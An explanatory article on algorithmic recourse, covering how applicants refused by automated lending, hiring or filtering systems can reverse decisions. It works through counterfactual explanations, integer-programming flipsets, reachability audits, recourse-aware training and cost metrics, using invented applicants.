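# Algorithmic recourse: how a refused applicant can reverse an automated decision, and when helping them also pays the decision-maker

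## What recourse means when a service refuses someone

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an automated system's refusal of a loan, job, benefit or other service by changing things within their control. It became a research topic in machine learning in the late 2010s, growing out of work on explaining automated decisions, and philosophers and legal scholars have since studied it too. Most of the examples come from lending.

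Ana, an invented applicant, asks a lender for a loan. The lender runs a model that adds up points for four features, each one an item of information about the applicant.

| Feature | Rule | Ana | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | plus 2 per $10,000 | $40,000 | +8 |
| Credit-card utilisation, the share of her limit in use | minus 1 per 10 percentage points | 80% | −8 |
| Time in current job | plus 1 per year | 1 year | +1 |
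| Past default on a debt | minus 10 if any | none | 0 |

Her score is 1. The lender's threshold for approval is 5, so it refuses her.

Ana could make up the missing 4 points in several ways. She would reach the required 5 if she paid her cards down to 40% of her limit, earned $60,000, or stayed in the same job for four more years. She could also combine smaller changes, such as earning $50,000 and paying her cards down to 60%. The feature values at which the model switches from refusal to approval form its decision boundary. If Ana's job and clean record stay the same, the boundary is a straight line on a chart of income against utilisation, running through $40,000 and 40%, $50,000 and 60%, and $60,000 and 80%.

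A recourse action is a specific set of changes that would get the applicant over the approval threshold. Income and credit utilisation are actionable features, at least in principle, because she can change them. A past default would be immutable because she cannot undo it. Time in her job is harder to classify because it increases as she waits, but she cannot speed it up.

### From explaining a decision to changing it

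The idea grew out of a debate over whether European data protection law gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, thought it nearly hopeless to explain the inner workings of a model with millions of parameters to a layperson, so they proposed a statement about the inputs instead. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000, who learns that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the values of the applicant's features and the different values, ideally as close to the original ones as possible, that would have changed the result.

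Finding one is a search in which the model stays put and the computer moves the inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's real features, $x'$ the altered features, $f$ the model, $y'$ the wanted score, and $d$ a measure of the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much hitting the wanted score matters, and in practice the program raises it until the score is close enough.

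The formula includes nothing about what a person can do. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The search returned a race of −0.65 for one student and 2.02 for another, although race could only be 0 or 1. Forcing race to take a permitted value and rescaling the distance measure fixed this in their examples, but neither fix rules out advice to change race from 0 to 1.

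The 2017 paper proposed three purposes for explanations: helping people understand a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what would have to change for a better result next time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the third into a checkable property of a model. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, call the 2019 paper the first to address recourse explicitly.

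Ustun and colleagues define recourse in two slightly different ways, as a person's ability "to change the decision of a model by altering actionable input variables" and as the ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Together, the definitions require the applicant to change the decision by changing things she is able to change, while the model stays the same. For Ustun and colleagues, an applicant with recourse can also alter her features in a way that guarantees approval.

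A counterfactual explanation can be true without showing an applicant what recourse she has. Suppose Ana had used only 40% of her limit but had once defaulted. Her score would be 8 − 4 + 1 − 10 = −5. One true counterfactual explanation is that she would have scored 5 without the default, but she cannot undo the default. She might still have recourse. If she paid off her cards in full and raised her income to $70,000, she would score 14 − 0 + 1 − 10 = 5. Those changes would be hard to make, but they are possible, and the explanation doesn't mention them.

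Ustun and colleagues' main complaint about the 2017 method is that it can return a change that no one could make, which leaves the applicant unable to tell whether a feasible change exists. (They also write that the method considers only changes observed in the training data, but that doesn't match the 2017 paper, where the search runs over input values directly.) Their own tool uses integer programming, a kind of optimisation over discrete choices, to find the easiest permitted change or prove that there is none. They use it to build a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision. In their hypothetical example, a refused borrower can go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

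Calling a change "actionable" is a judgement about a particular person's life, but the formal definition takes that judgement as an input someone else has already made. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open either account, and that an American with a large, high-interest student loan may never manage to pay it down.

### Does she have to know?

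Under Ustun and colleagues' definition, Ana has recourse whether or not anyone tells her about the 40%. Other writers' definitions require that someone tell her.

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than fifty technical papers in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* and found several overlapping definitions. One defines recourse as the set of changes itself, whereas Ustun and colleagues define it as the ability to make them. The survey proposes a unified definition, in which a person achieves recourse when they can understand an unfavourable decision and act accordingly. So a lender offers recourse when it tells an applicant why it refused the loan and what they can do to get it in future.

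Karimi and colleagues then distinguish the questions more clearly by asking what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have led the applicant to develop that profile. For Ana, one such profile has an income of $60,000. The actions might be asking for a raise, taking a second job or moving to another employer, and some of these would also change other parts of her file. Answering the question about actions therefore requires knowing how her features affect one another, while the question about profiles requires only the model. According to the survey, the vast majority of the literature had answered only the question about profiles, even where papers referred to advice.

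Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse more broadly still, as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies", and it has to work across many situations that might arise, not only the present one. They distinguish exercising recourse, which means getting one decision reversed, from enjoying it, which means being able to get bad decisions reversed and knowing it. They compare recourse to friendship, since a friend is someone who would favour you if things went badly, and a single favour doesn't establish that. They base a moral argument on this idea, about people's ability to make long-term plans.

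Their version also drops the assumption that the applicant must act alone. They describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to reimburse a treatment, calling it "non-routine". The patient can't concentrate for more than a few hours a day, so recourse has to include what family and friends can do on the patient's behalf.

The narrow definition seems better for measurement because it lets a researcher count, for any model, how many refused people could reverse the decision, and separately how many of them have been told how. A combined measure would not distinguish a lender whose model gives people no way to reverse a refusal from a lender that doesn't tell them how to do it. But the narrow definition makes the large assumption that the refusal was correct.

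### When the refusal is wrong

Suppose Ana had already paid her cards down to 40% but the lender's file still showed the old balance. Her true score would already be 5, so she would need someone to correct the record rather than a recourse action.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call the remedy for faulty or incomplete data "appeal", and the remedy for a refusal based on correct data "recourse narrowly conceived". Their broad recourse covers both. In a summary also titled *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Alfano (2023) describes recourse as instructions for the easiest way to reverse a decision, either by correcting the record or by addressing one's shortcomings. His main example is Robodebt, the automated scheme that replaced the Australian government's manual fraud detection in 2016 and produced nearly half a million false accusations of welfare fraud. Advice on how to look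 less like a fraudster would have insulted the people falsely accused, because they had done nothing that needed fixing.

One message can serve both situations. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a notice that lists the changes that would lead to approval, then tells applicants to contact a named authority if they believe their profile should already look like this, and otherwise to make the changes by a given date. If Ana read that 40% utilisation would have been enough, she would see at once that the file was wrong. Wachter and colleagues had considered using counterfactual explanations to find such errors in 2017. They noted that European law lets people correct inaccurate data but does not oblige the company to say which data mattered, so an applicant might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual explanation narrows the search to a few.

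An applicant can dispute a refusal on grounds other than bad data. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) compare recourse with contesting. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she would not repay as things stand, and looks for changes that would alter both that fact and the decision, whereas an applicant contesting the decision maintains that she would have repaid. Besides incorrect feature values, they name two kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards.

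One ground is evidence about something the model has no feature for. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. The other ground is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender reran its training procedure 100 times, varying only arbitrary settings, and 30 of the resulting models approved Ana while 70 refused her. Whichever answer her features warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong. So if the lender's model is in effect a random pick from that pool, the chance that it has misjudged her is roughly 30% or more. This looks like a weaker ground than a wrong balance, because it shows that the refusal was unreliable but not that approval would have been right.

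Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision. An applicant seeking recourse wants a better result from a future decision and cooperates, trusting that the model is sound and the advice honest. An applicant who contests a past decision suspects that something went wrong. The two also need different information. A rejected job candidate who wants to do better next time can use the fact that one more internship would have got him an interview. To challenge the rejection, he needs to know whether it depended on features that should have played no part, such as race or age, most of which he can't change.

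Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a candidate whom a hiring model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A method that looks for the smallest change, or for an actionable one, may report only the year of experience. Kenji would then work on gaining experience without knowing he had grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual explanation can be expected both to show applicants how to get accepted and to reveal grounds for a challenge. They are more pessimistic than Wachter and colleagues were. The work of providing every counterfactual that a challenger might need also grows quickly, because combinations of features need checking as well as single ones. A model may favour white men, for example, without favouring white people or men in general.

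Freiesleben and colleagues are harsher. They argue that a counterfactual explanation, even combined with a sound intuition that similar people deserve similar treatment, proves only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar to her. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the decision-maker got the facts right and set aside disputes over its principles, while Kenji's complaint is that race should not count at all.

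### Other services, and a looser use of the word

Ustun and colleagues say models should provide recourse in hiring, insurance and the allocation of public services, and Karimi and colleagues add bail and prescribing medication. The same terms (person, features, threshold and refusal) apply easily to all of these cases.

Content filters fit the idea of recourse less well. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) studies chatbots whose replies pass through a toxicity filter, which estimates how likely a piece of text is to be offensive and blocks it above some threshold. The filter blocks only the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, so the user is refused an answer. Such filters wrongly flag a good deal of African American English and of the mock rudeness common among queer speakers, and they may block a reply to "What is queer theory?"

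Chien and colleagues replaced the single threshold with two. Replies scoring below 0.35 went through, and those above 0.7 stayed blocked. For scores in between, the program asked users whether they wanted to see the reply and whether to let similar wording through in future. The scores came from Perspective API, which will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

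This is hardly recourse by the 2019 definition, because the boundary moves while the user's features stay the same. It is as if the lender let Ana choose a threshold of 1. A lender won't do that, because it bears the loss if she fails to repay, whereas the reader of a rude reply bears most of the harm herself. The cap of 0.7 limits the part of the risk, such as legal liability, that falls on the platform.

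The pilot had 30 volunteers from inside Google DeepMind, 27 of whom passed an attention check, and each chatted with both versions of the system. Given the choice, they looked at the blocked reply every time, and 68.3% of the time they let similar wording through afterwards. Average usability ratings rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, so the results are weak evidence about the communities that the filters misjudge. With the new controls, people unexpectedly agreed less that the chatbot let them modify its responses. Chien and colleagues suggest that being offered a choice led users to expect more control over the chatbot than they got.

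## Finding the cheapest change that reverses a decision

Several changes would take Ana from 1 point to the 5 she needs, and some would cost her far more effort than others. Ustun and colleagues express the search for the easiest one as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad \text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of the applicant's present features, and $a$ lists changes to them, with a zero for each feature that stays the same, so $x+a$ is the profile she would have afterwards. The model $f$ returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The action set $A(x)$ contains every combination of changes open to someone who starts from $x$. The cost function measures the effort each combination takes, and it depends on $x$ because the same change can be harder from one starting point than from another. The solution is the recourse action that takes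 the least effort.

Approval is a strict condition here, and the action set excludes changes the applicant can't make, unlike in the 2017 search by Wachter and colleagues.

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Ana's lender uses one. With income in units of $10,000 and utilisation in units of ten percentage points, it approves an applicant when

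$$2\cdot\text{income} - \text{utilisation} + \text{years in job} - 10\cdot\text{default} - 5 \;\ge\; 0$$

Ana's file gives 8 − 8 + 1 − 0 − 5 = −4, so her changes have to add at least 4 points.

### The action set

Each restriction on what a person can change becomes a condition on $a_j$, the change to feature $j$.

| Restriction | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | $a_j = 0$ | A past default |
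| One-way change | $a_j \ge 0$ | Years in a job, if she stays in it |
| Whole numbers only | $a_j$ is an integer | Number of credit cards |
| Bounds | $x_j + a_j$ stays between two limits | Utilisation can't fall below 0% |

Suppose Ana has one year to act and can raise her income by at most $10,000. Her income can then stay the same or rise by one step, her time in the job can stay the same or rise by a year, and her utilisation can take any of nine values from 80% down to 0%. That makes 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 combinations, including doing nothing, and 26 of them would get her the loan.

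To choose among them she needs prices. Let each 10 points of utilisation cost her 1 unit of effort, a $10,000 rise in income 3 units, and a further year in the job 1 unit. (The prices are invented, and choosing realistic ones is a problem in its own right.)

| Option | Utilisation | Income | Time in job | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $40,000 | 1 year | 4 | 4 |
| B | 60% | $50,000 | 1 year | 2 + 2 | 5 |
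| C | 70% | $50,000 | 2 years | 1 + 2 + 1 | 5 |
| D | 50% | $40,000 | 2 years | 3 + 1 | 4 |

A and D tie for the lowest possible cost, 4 units. Ana needs 4 points, and each point costs 1 unit if she gets it by paying down her cards or staying in her job, or 1.5 units if she gets it through income. This result depends on the cost assigned to each change. If a raise cost Ana 1 unit instead of 3, B and C would have the lowest cost, at 3 units each.

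### Why Ben has no recourse

Ben's file is identical to Ana's except that he once defaulted on a debt, so his score is −9. He has the same year to act and the same limit on how much he can raise his income. Paying off his cards completely would add 8 points, the raise would add 2 and the extra year would add 1. That would bring his score to 2, which is 3 short of the threshold.

This answers the question for Ben without a search through his 36 combinations. A linear model adds up the points from each feature separately, so if the features can also change independently, he reaches his highest possible score by moving each one to its best permitted value. Ustun and colleagues prove this for linear models in general. If the highest reachable score falls short, no action in $A(x)$ can reverse the decision.

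The proof depends on the limits. Without the $10,000 cap, Ben could get the loan by raising his income to $110,000 and changing nothing else. His cheapest route would be to clear his cards, stay another year and earn $65,000, at a cost of 16.5 units compared with Ana's 4. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits for features such as income, so that nobody counts as stuck only because an analyst guessed too low. With loose limits, some people will count as having recourse that they can't realistically use, but an auditor can spot them by their high costs.

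The lender could also change what it records. Ustun and colleagues trained models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers and traced the lack of recourse to a feature like Ben's, which marked whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that marks a recent default. Ben would then be in Ana's position once his default was old enough.

### The integer program and the flipset

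Thirty-six combinations are easy to check by hand, but a model with 20 features and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰. Ustun and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as an integer program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

$$\min \sum_{j}\sum_{k} c_{jk}\,v_{jk}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j} w_j a_j \ge -w\cdot x,\qquad a_j=\sum_k a_{jk}\,v_{jk},\qquad u_j+\sum_k v_{jk}=1$$

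For each actionable feature $j$, the analyst lists the permitted changes $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, \dots$ and computes the cost $c_{jk}$ of each in advance. The unknowns $u_j$ and $v_{jk}$ are each 0 or 1. Setting $v_{jk}$ to 1 selects change $k$ for feature $j$, and setting $u_j$ to 1 leaves the feature alone. The first condition requires the points gained, at weights $w_j$, to cover the applicant's shortfall $-w\cdot x$, which is 4 for Ana. The middle condition sets each feature's change to the selected one, and the last ensures that exactly one option is selected per feature.

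Because the costs are a list of numbers, they can follow any pattern. For example, the last 10 points of Ana's utilisation could cost more than the first 10. An analyst can also add rules, such as letting only one feature in a group change.

Standard software solves such programs without trying every combination. It splits the possibilities into groups, calculates a limit on how well any member of each group could do, and discards groups that can't beat the best action found so far. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to return either the cheapest action or a proof that none exists. Listing the changes in steps can make the action slightly more expensive than necessary, but it can't lead to a false proof that no action exists, provided that each feature's list includes the largest possible change in each direction.

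One answer may not suit the applicant, so the program runs in a loop to build the flipset. After finding the cheapest action, it adds a condition that forbids changing that exact combination of features and solves the problem again. It stops when it has as many items as the analyst wants or when no solution remains. For Ana, the loop would return A, B, C and D and then stop, because a raise and an extra year in the job together add only 3 points. From the complete list, Ana also learns that she can't avoid paying down her cards.

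Ustun and colleagues' program found that one person refused by their most accurate credit-card model would have been approved if the person's latest payment had been $790 instead of nothing. A payment of $515 would also have worked if the person had had a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one.

A flipset can mislead applicants by omitting the features that must stay the same. Suppose Ana follows option A but changes employers while she pays down her cards. Her time in the job falls to zero, her score is 4, and the lender refuses her again. Ustun and colleagues suggest either telling applicants which other features must not change or recommending slightly more than the minimum change as a buffer.

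Lenders, on the other hand, may worry that a flipset reveals too much about their model. Ana's four options let a reader work out that $10,000 of income counts the same as 20 points of utilisation, and that a year in the job counts the same as 10 points. Ustun and colleagues propose calculating how many such actions someone would need to reconstruct a proprietary model, so that a lender can judge the risk.

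### When a linear model leaves everyone a way back

Ustun and colleagues also give conditions that make it unnecessary to check each applicant for recourse. A linear model provides recourse to everyone if people can change all of its features to any value and it doesn't give everybody the same answer. Such a model approves at least one profile, and every refused applicant can reach it. If a model uses only immutable features, no refused applicant has recourse.

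Most models use both actionable and immutable features. If features have no limits, a person can reverse a refusal by changing a single actionable one as far as necessary, as Ben could with his income. If features do have limits, one immutable feature can be enough to leave some people with no way to reverse the decision.

"Can change" has to mean that a feature can change in either direction and from any starting value. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an invented set of 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features, whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both can go from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model for these data refuses only the 42 people who answer yes to both. None of them can do anything to reverse the decision, even though 15 would have repaid.

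The model is the best possible for those data, so this result doesn't come from a flaw in the training. Ustun and colleagues construct a similar case in which the most accurate classifier approves only people who have all of several features, so anyone who lacks an immutable feature among them can never be approved. A decision-maker therefore can't always have both maximum accuracy and recourse for everyone, although these invented cases don't show how often the two conflict.

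### Searching models that are not linear

Many modern models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, aren't linear. They can give a feature more weight for some people than for others, so adding up the gains from the best change to each feature no longer gives the highest reachable score.

For a neural network, a computer can calculate how the score would respond to a slight change in each feature, move the features a little in the most helpful direction, and repeat. This is essentially the 2017 method. It stops when no small step helps, although a larger one might. It also tends to produce fractions where only whole numbers make sense, and it doesn't work on decision trees, whose output is constant almost everywhere and then jumps.

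Another option is to approximate the model near the applicant with a linear one and run the integer program on that. If the approximation is poor, the recommended action may not lead to approval. A third approach is to search the profiles of past applicants, or a large batch of generated profiles, for an approved one that the applicant could match.

All of these methods can find a valid action, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. In *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) ran several search methods on the same neural networks. One network predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in the United States. Among the people who received the unfavourable prediction, following the slope found a working change for 57.9%, the linear approximation for 15.6%, and a quick single-step method for none. Relying on the single-step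 method alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that nobody had recourse.

### Proving that no action exists

Kothari and colleagues propose checking every profile that a person could reach. The reachable set is

$$R_A(x)=\{\,x+a \;:\; a\in A(x)\,\}$$

and for Ana it has 36 members. The auditor puts each one through the model. If the model approves any of them, she has recourse, and if it refuses them all, she doesn't. The method works for any type of model because it only needs the model's answers.

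To list every profile an applicant can reach, an integer program finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting profile to the list, forbids that change and repeats until no permitted changes are left. The list grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program splits the features into groups that don't constrain one another, lists the options for each group and combines them. Two people who differ only in immutable features can use the same list of combinations. Ana and Ben have the same 36, and only the model's predictions differ. The list can also be reused for any other model the lender is considering.

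If the full list would take too long, a partial one can still show that a person has recourse, but it can't show that she doesn't. When a partial list turns up no recourse, the method reports the case as undecided.

An auditor can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without querying the model. Suppose the lender's records include 1,000 people who repaid, and 60 of them have profiles that Ana could reach. If a model wrongly refuses fewer than 60 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 60, so Ana has recourse. Kothari and colleagues prove that this holds for every model whose rate of wrongly refusing good payers is below the share of good payers within the person's reach. The dataset must be large enough to include good payers within that reach.

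They applied the method to three lending datasets, using only restrictions that hold for everybody, such as not being able to get younger. They tested logistic regression, which is linear, and XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each model, the table gives the percentage of refused people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
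|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model is consistently better. On the home equity data, XGBoost ranked the good payer above the bad one in 78.8% of pairs and the random forest in 78.5%, but the forest left 9 percentage points more of its refused applicants without recourse. A lender could therefore choose XGBoost there without ranking applicants any worse. On the largest dataset, the forest left almost no refused applicants without recourse, but it ranked only 79.3% of pairs correctly, against 84.4% for XGBoost.

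These figures are probably too low, because real applicants also face obstacles that don't apply to everybody. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that such an audit can flag a model as harmful but can't certify it as safe.

The same experiments show that the usual tools are unreliable for this purpose. DiCE, a widely used program that generates several counterfactual explanations at once, found none for 42.7% of the people whom XGBoost refused on the home equity data, even though about half of that 42.7% had recourse.

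Tools can also recommend impossible changes. The version of Ustun and colleagues' program that Kothari and colleagues tested handles restrictions on single features but not links between features. For example, someone who waits three years after a missed payment will also have three more years of credit history. On the home equity data, 41.1% of the people refused by the logistic regression received advice that broke at least one rule of this kind.

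Kothari and colleagues then varied the rules in the program. When the rules only kept immutable features fixed and whole-number features whole, 99.9% of refused people seemed to have recourse. Adding the rule that some features can change in only one direction cut this to 85.9%, and the true figure with all the rules was 77.8%.

An incomplete list of rules can therefore lead to impossible advice, but it doesn't invalidate a proof that no action will work. If an analyst forgets a rule, the action set is too large, so the program may recommend an action the applicant can't take. But if even the larger set contains no successful action, neither does the correct one. If the limits are too tight, the recommended action will be possible, but a proof like Ben's may be wrong.

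The method can prove that someone has no recourse only when features take discrete values, so Kothari and colleagues grouped continuous features such as income into bands. It also assumes that changing one feature affects another in a fixed way, when in practice the effect is often likely but not certain.

### Proofs for whole groups

Checking whether the people in a dataset have recourse leaves out those who haven't applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for ranges of feature values within which nobody has recourse, and call them confined regions. At Ben's lender, one such region covers anybody with a past default, an income of up to $50,000 and no more than a year in the job. They will fail whatever their utilisation, because even the best-placed of them could reach only 12 + 2 − 10 = 4 points under the same limits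 as Ben.

The method relies on Farkas' lemma. According to this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying some of them by positive numbers and adding the results can always produce an obvious contradiction. In Ben's case, adding up the limits on his three changes shows that he can gain at most 11 points, but he needs 14. The program searches for the largest range of applicants for which such a contradiction exists. The method works only for linear models.

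Lawless and colleagues tested it on groups of people who shared the same immutable features. On the home equity data, checking all the training records in each group suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but the true figure was 54.2%. In the 37.4% of groups that made up the difference, some possible applicant would have had no recourse, but the records included no such person.

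The method needs no personal data, so outsiders can use it on any published scoring system. Lawless and colleagues applied it to the tool Pennsylvania uses to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, which counts anyone with a score under 5 as low risk. They held only age and gender fixed and let every part of a person's criminal history change. They still found two groups that could never count as low risk, one of which was men aged 21 to 25.

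### Training a model to leave recourse open

A lender that finds many people in Ben's position can drop the features responsible or choose another model. It can also make recourse part of the training. Ross and colleagues train neural networks to minimise

$$\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\cdot\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(g(x+\delta),1)$$

averaged over the training data. The function $g$ gives the model's score, $y$ is what actually happened, and $\ell$ measures how far the score is from the right answer. The first term is ordinary training. In the second, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, $\delta$ is one of them, and 1 stands for approval, so the term is large when even the best permitted change leaves a person far from approval. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

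The training encourages the model to change its answer only from refusal to approval, and only in response to changes that people could make. This reverses adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input.

Ross and colleagues report lower accuracy on all four datasets, although they write that their approach improves recourse "without noticeably reducing accuracy". In the table, recourse is the share of refused people for whom following the slope found a change that reversed the decision.

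| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, recourse training | Recourse, ordinary training | Recourse, recourse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

The bail model appears to have gained recourse with little loss of accuracy, while the German credit model lost more than 7 points of accuracy for 6 points of recourse. The COMPAS result is less impressive because, judging by the other figures, the share of people receiving the favourable prediction rose from roughly 73% to 98%, and it is easy to give recourse to the few people a model still refuses.

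Ross and colleagues, however, tuned the models for a different measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of approved people who deserved approval with the share of deserving people who were approved. The F1 score fell by 0.015 to 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1.

After training, they also use separate data to set the approval threshold low enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of people either get approved or have recourse. On three of the datasets this had little effect on the F1 score, but on the income data it lowered the recourse-trained model's score from 0.636 to 0.526. Under the same guarantee, the ordinary model's score fell from 0.697 to 0.400.

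This training follows the slope of the model's score, so it can't work on decision trees. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how trees are built. A tree sorts people by asking one question after another, such as whether income is above $50,000, until each person reaches an end point marked approve or refuse. The method chooses each question to limit both errors and the number of people without an easy enough way to get approved. If too many people still lack one, it then switches some end points from refuse to approve, choosing those that help the most people for the fewest extra errors. For random forests, which take a majority vote of many trees, the method uses only the first step.

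Kanamori and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary trees and forests on almost all of their four datasets, with more people having recourse. The actions were also easier, as measured by the largest change in a person's percentile on any one feature. For forests on home equity data, the average fell from 44.7 percentile points to 28.3. But the forests generally became worse at ranking people as the researchers put more weight on recourse.

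The simplest remedy is to train only on features that people can change, but on the credit-card data this produced a model that approved everyone.

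## Measuring how many people have recourse and how hard it is

Ana has recourse and Ben doesn't, but two cases aren't enough to judge how the lender's model affects refused people in general. To find out, an auditor runs the search for every refused applicant in a large sample and summarises the results. Researchers mostly use six measures.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
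| Feasibility | Share of refused people for whom at least one recourse action exists | How hard the action is |
| Cost | Effort of the cheapest action, usually as a median or average | Everyone who has no action, because they have no cost to average |
| Validity | Share of people whom the model would approve if they followed the advice | Whether they can follow it |
| Number of features changed | How many items in the file have to differ | How large each change is |
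| Plausibility | How closely the target profile resembles those of real people | Whether this applicant can get there |
| Diversity | How much the options for one person differ from each other | Whether any of them is good |

Feasibility depends on the model and on what applicants can change. Validity also depends on the method that produces the advice, which can miss feasible actions. Ustun and colleagues point out that both depend on the approval threshold too. Ana can reach at most 12 points within her year, so she would lose recourse if the lender raised its threshold from 5 to 13. Validity normally means approval by today's model, which the lender may replace before she reapplies.

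*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) measures plausibility as the average distance between the target profile and the five most similar profiles in the training data. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) counts a target as plausible if it is at least as likely as the person's present profile under a statistical model of the population. Under that rule, someone with a very unusual profile can be advised to adopt a slightly less unusual one. Both measures compare the target with other people's profiles, so they don't show whether a particular applicant can reach it. Plenty of applicants earn $50,000, but Ana may not be able to if her employer has frozen pay.

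Diversity can be measured by counting the options, and Ana's flipset has four. It is more commonly measured as the average distance between each pair of options, so options can score well for being far apart even if they are useless. Ahmed and colleagues compared several methods that offer up to five options per person, using a linear model trained on German credit data. CEMSP's options were the most varied, with an average distance of 1.25, against 0.79 for DiCE's. But only 38% of CEMSP's options would have reversed the decision, compared with all of DiCE's.

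### Three formulas for effort

Cost is the hardest of the six to define, because it needs a number for how much effort a change takes. The simplest formula is a weighted distance, given here as in Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{R_j}$$

Here $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are the present and target values of feature $j$, $R_j$ is the difference between the feature's largest and smallest values, and the weight $w_j$ measures how hard the feature is to change. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the unweighted distance that many methods minimise, which researchers call proximity.

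The effort units given earlier for Ana's changes measure a weighted distance. If applicants' incomes span $200,000, a $10,000 raise covers 0.05 of the range, and a weight of 60 turns that into 3 units. Dividing by the range is a problem because the range depends on the most extreme applicants. If one very rich applicant stretches it to $1 million, the same raise counts for a fifth as much.

Ustun and colleagues avoid this by measuring changes in percentiles. Let $Q_j(v)$ be the share of the population whose value for feature $j$ is $v$ or lower. Their maximum percentile shift is the largest move on any single feature:

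$$\max_j \left|Q_j(x_j+a_j)-Q_j(x_j)\right|$$

Their total log-percentile shift adds up the moves on all features and makes moves near the top more expensive:

$$\sum_j \log\frac{1-Q_j(x_j)}{1-Q_j(x_j+a_j)}$$

(Their paper has the fraction inverted, which would give every upward move a negative cost.) Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a cost of 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69.

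Suppose Ana is at the 20th percentile for both income and time in her job, and at the 15th for utilisation. Utilisation is ranked from highest to lowest, so a higher percentile is better. The table gives invented percentile shifts for each of her four options and the cost under each formula.

| Option | Utilisation shift | Income shift | Job shift | Summed units | Maximum shift | Total log shift |
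|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | none | none | 4 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.13 | none | 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.28 | none | 0.12 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

A and D are easiest by summed units, C by maximum shift, and B by total log shift. Ana and the lender's model are the same in all three columns, so which change a lender tells her is the easiest way to get the loan depends partly on the formula.

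C does well on the maximum shift because only the largest move counts. Once Ana has moved 0.13 on income, moving up to 0.13 on every other feature doesn't raise her score, so the measure ignores the difficulty of making three changes at once. Ustun and colleagues still recommend it for audits because it is easy to interpret. If the smallest maximum shift that reverses a decision is 0.25, every action that works moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. An auditor can also run the search once with loose limits and count the people whose smallest maximum shift is above 0.5, who would lose recourse if nobody could move any feature more than 50 percentiles. For flipsets, which aim to suggest easy changes, Ustun and colleagues prefer the total log shift.

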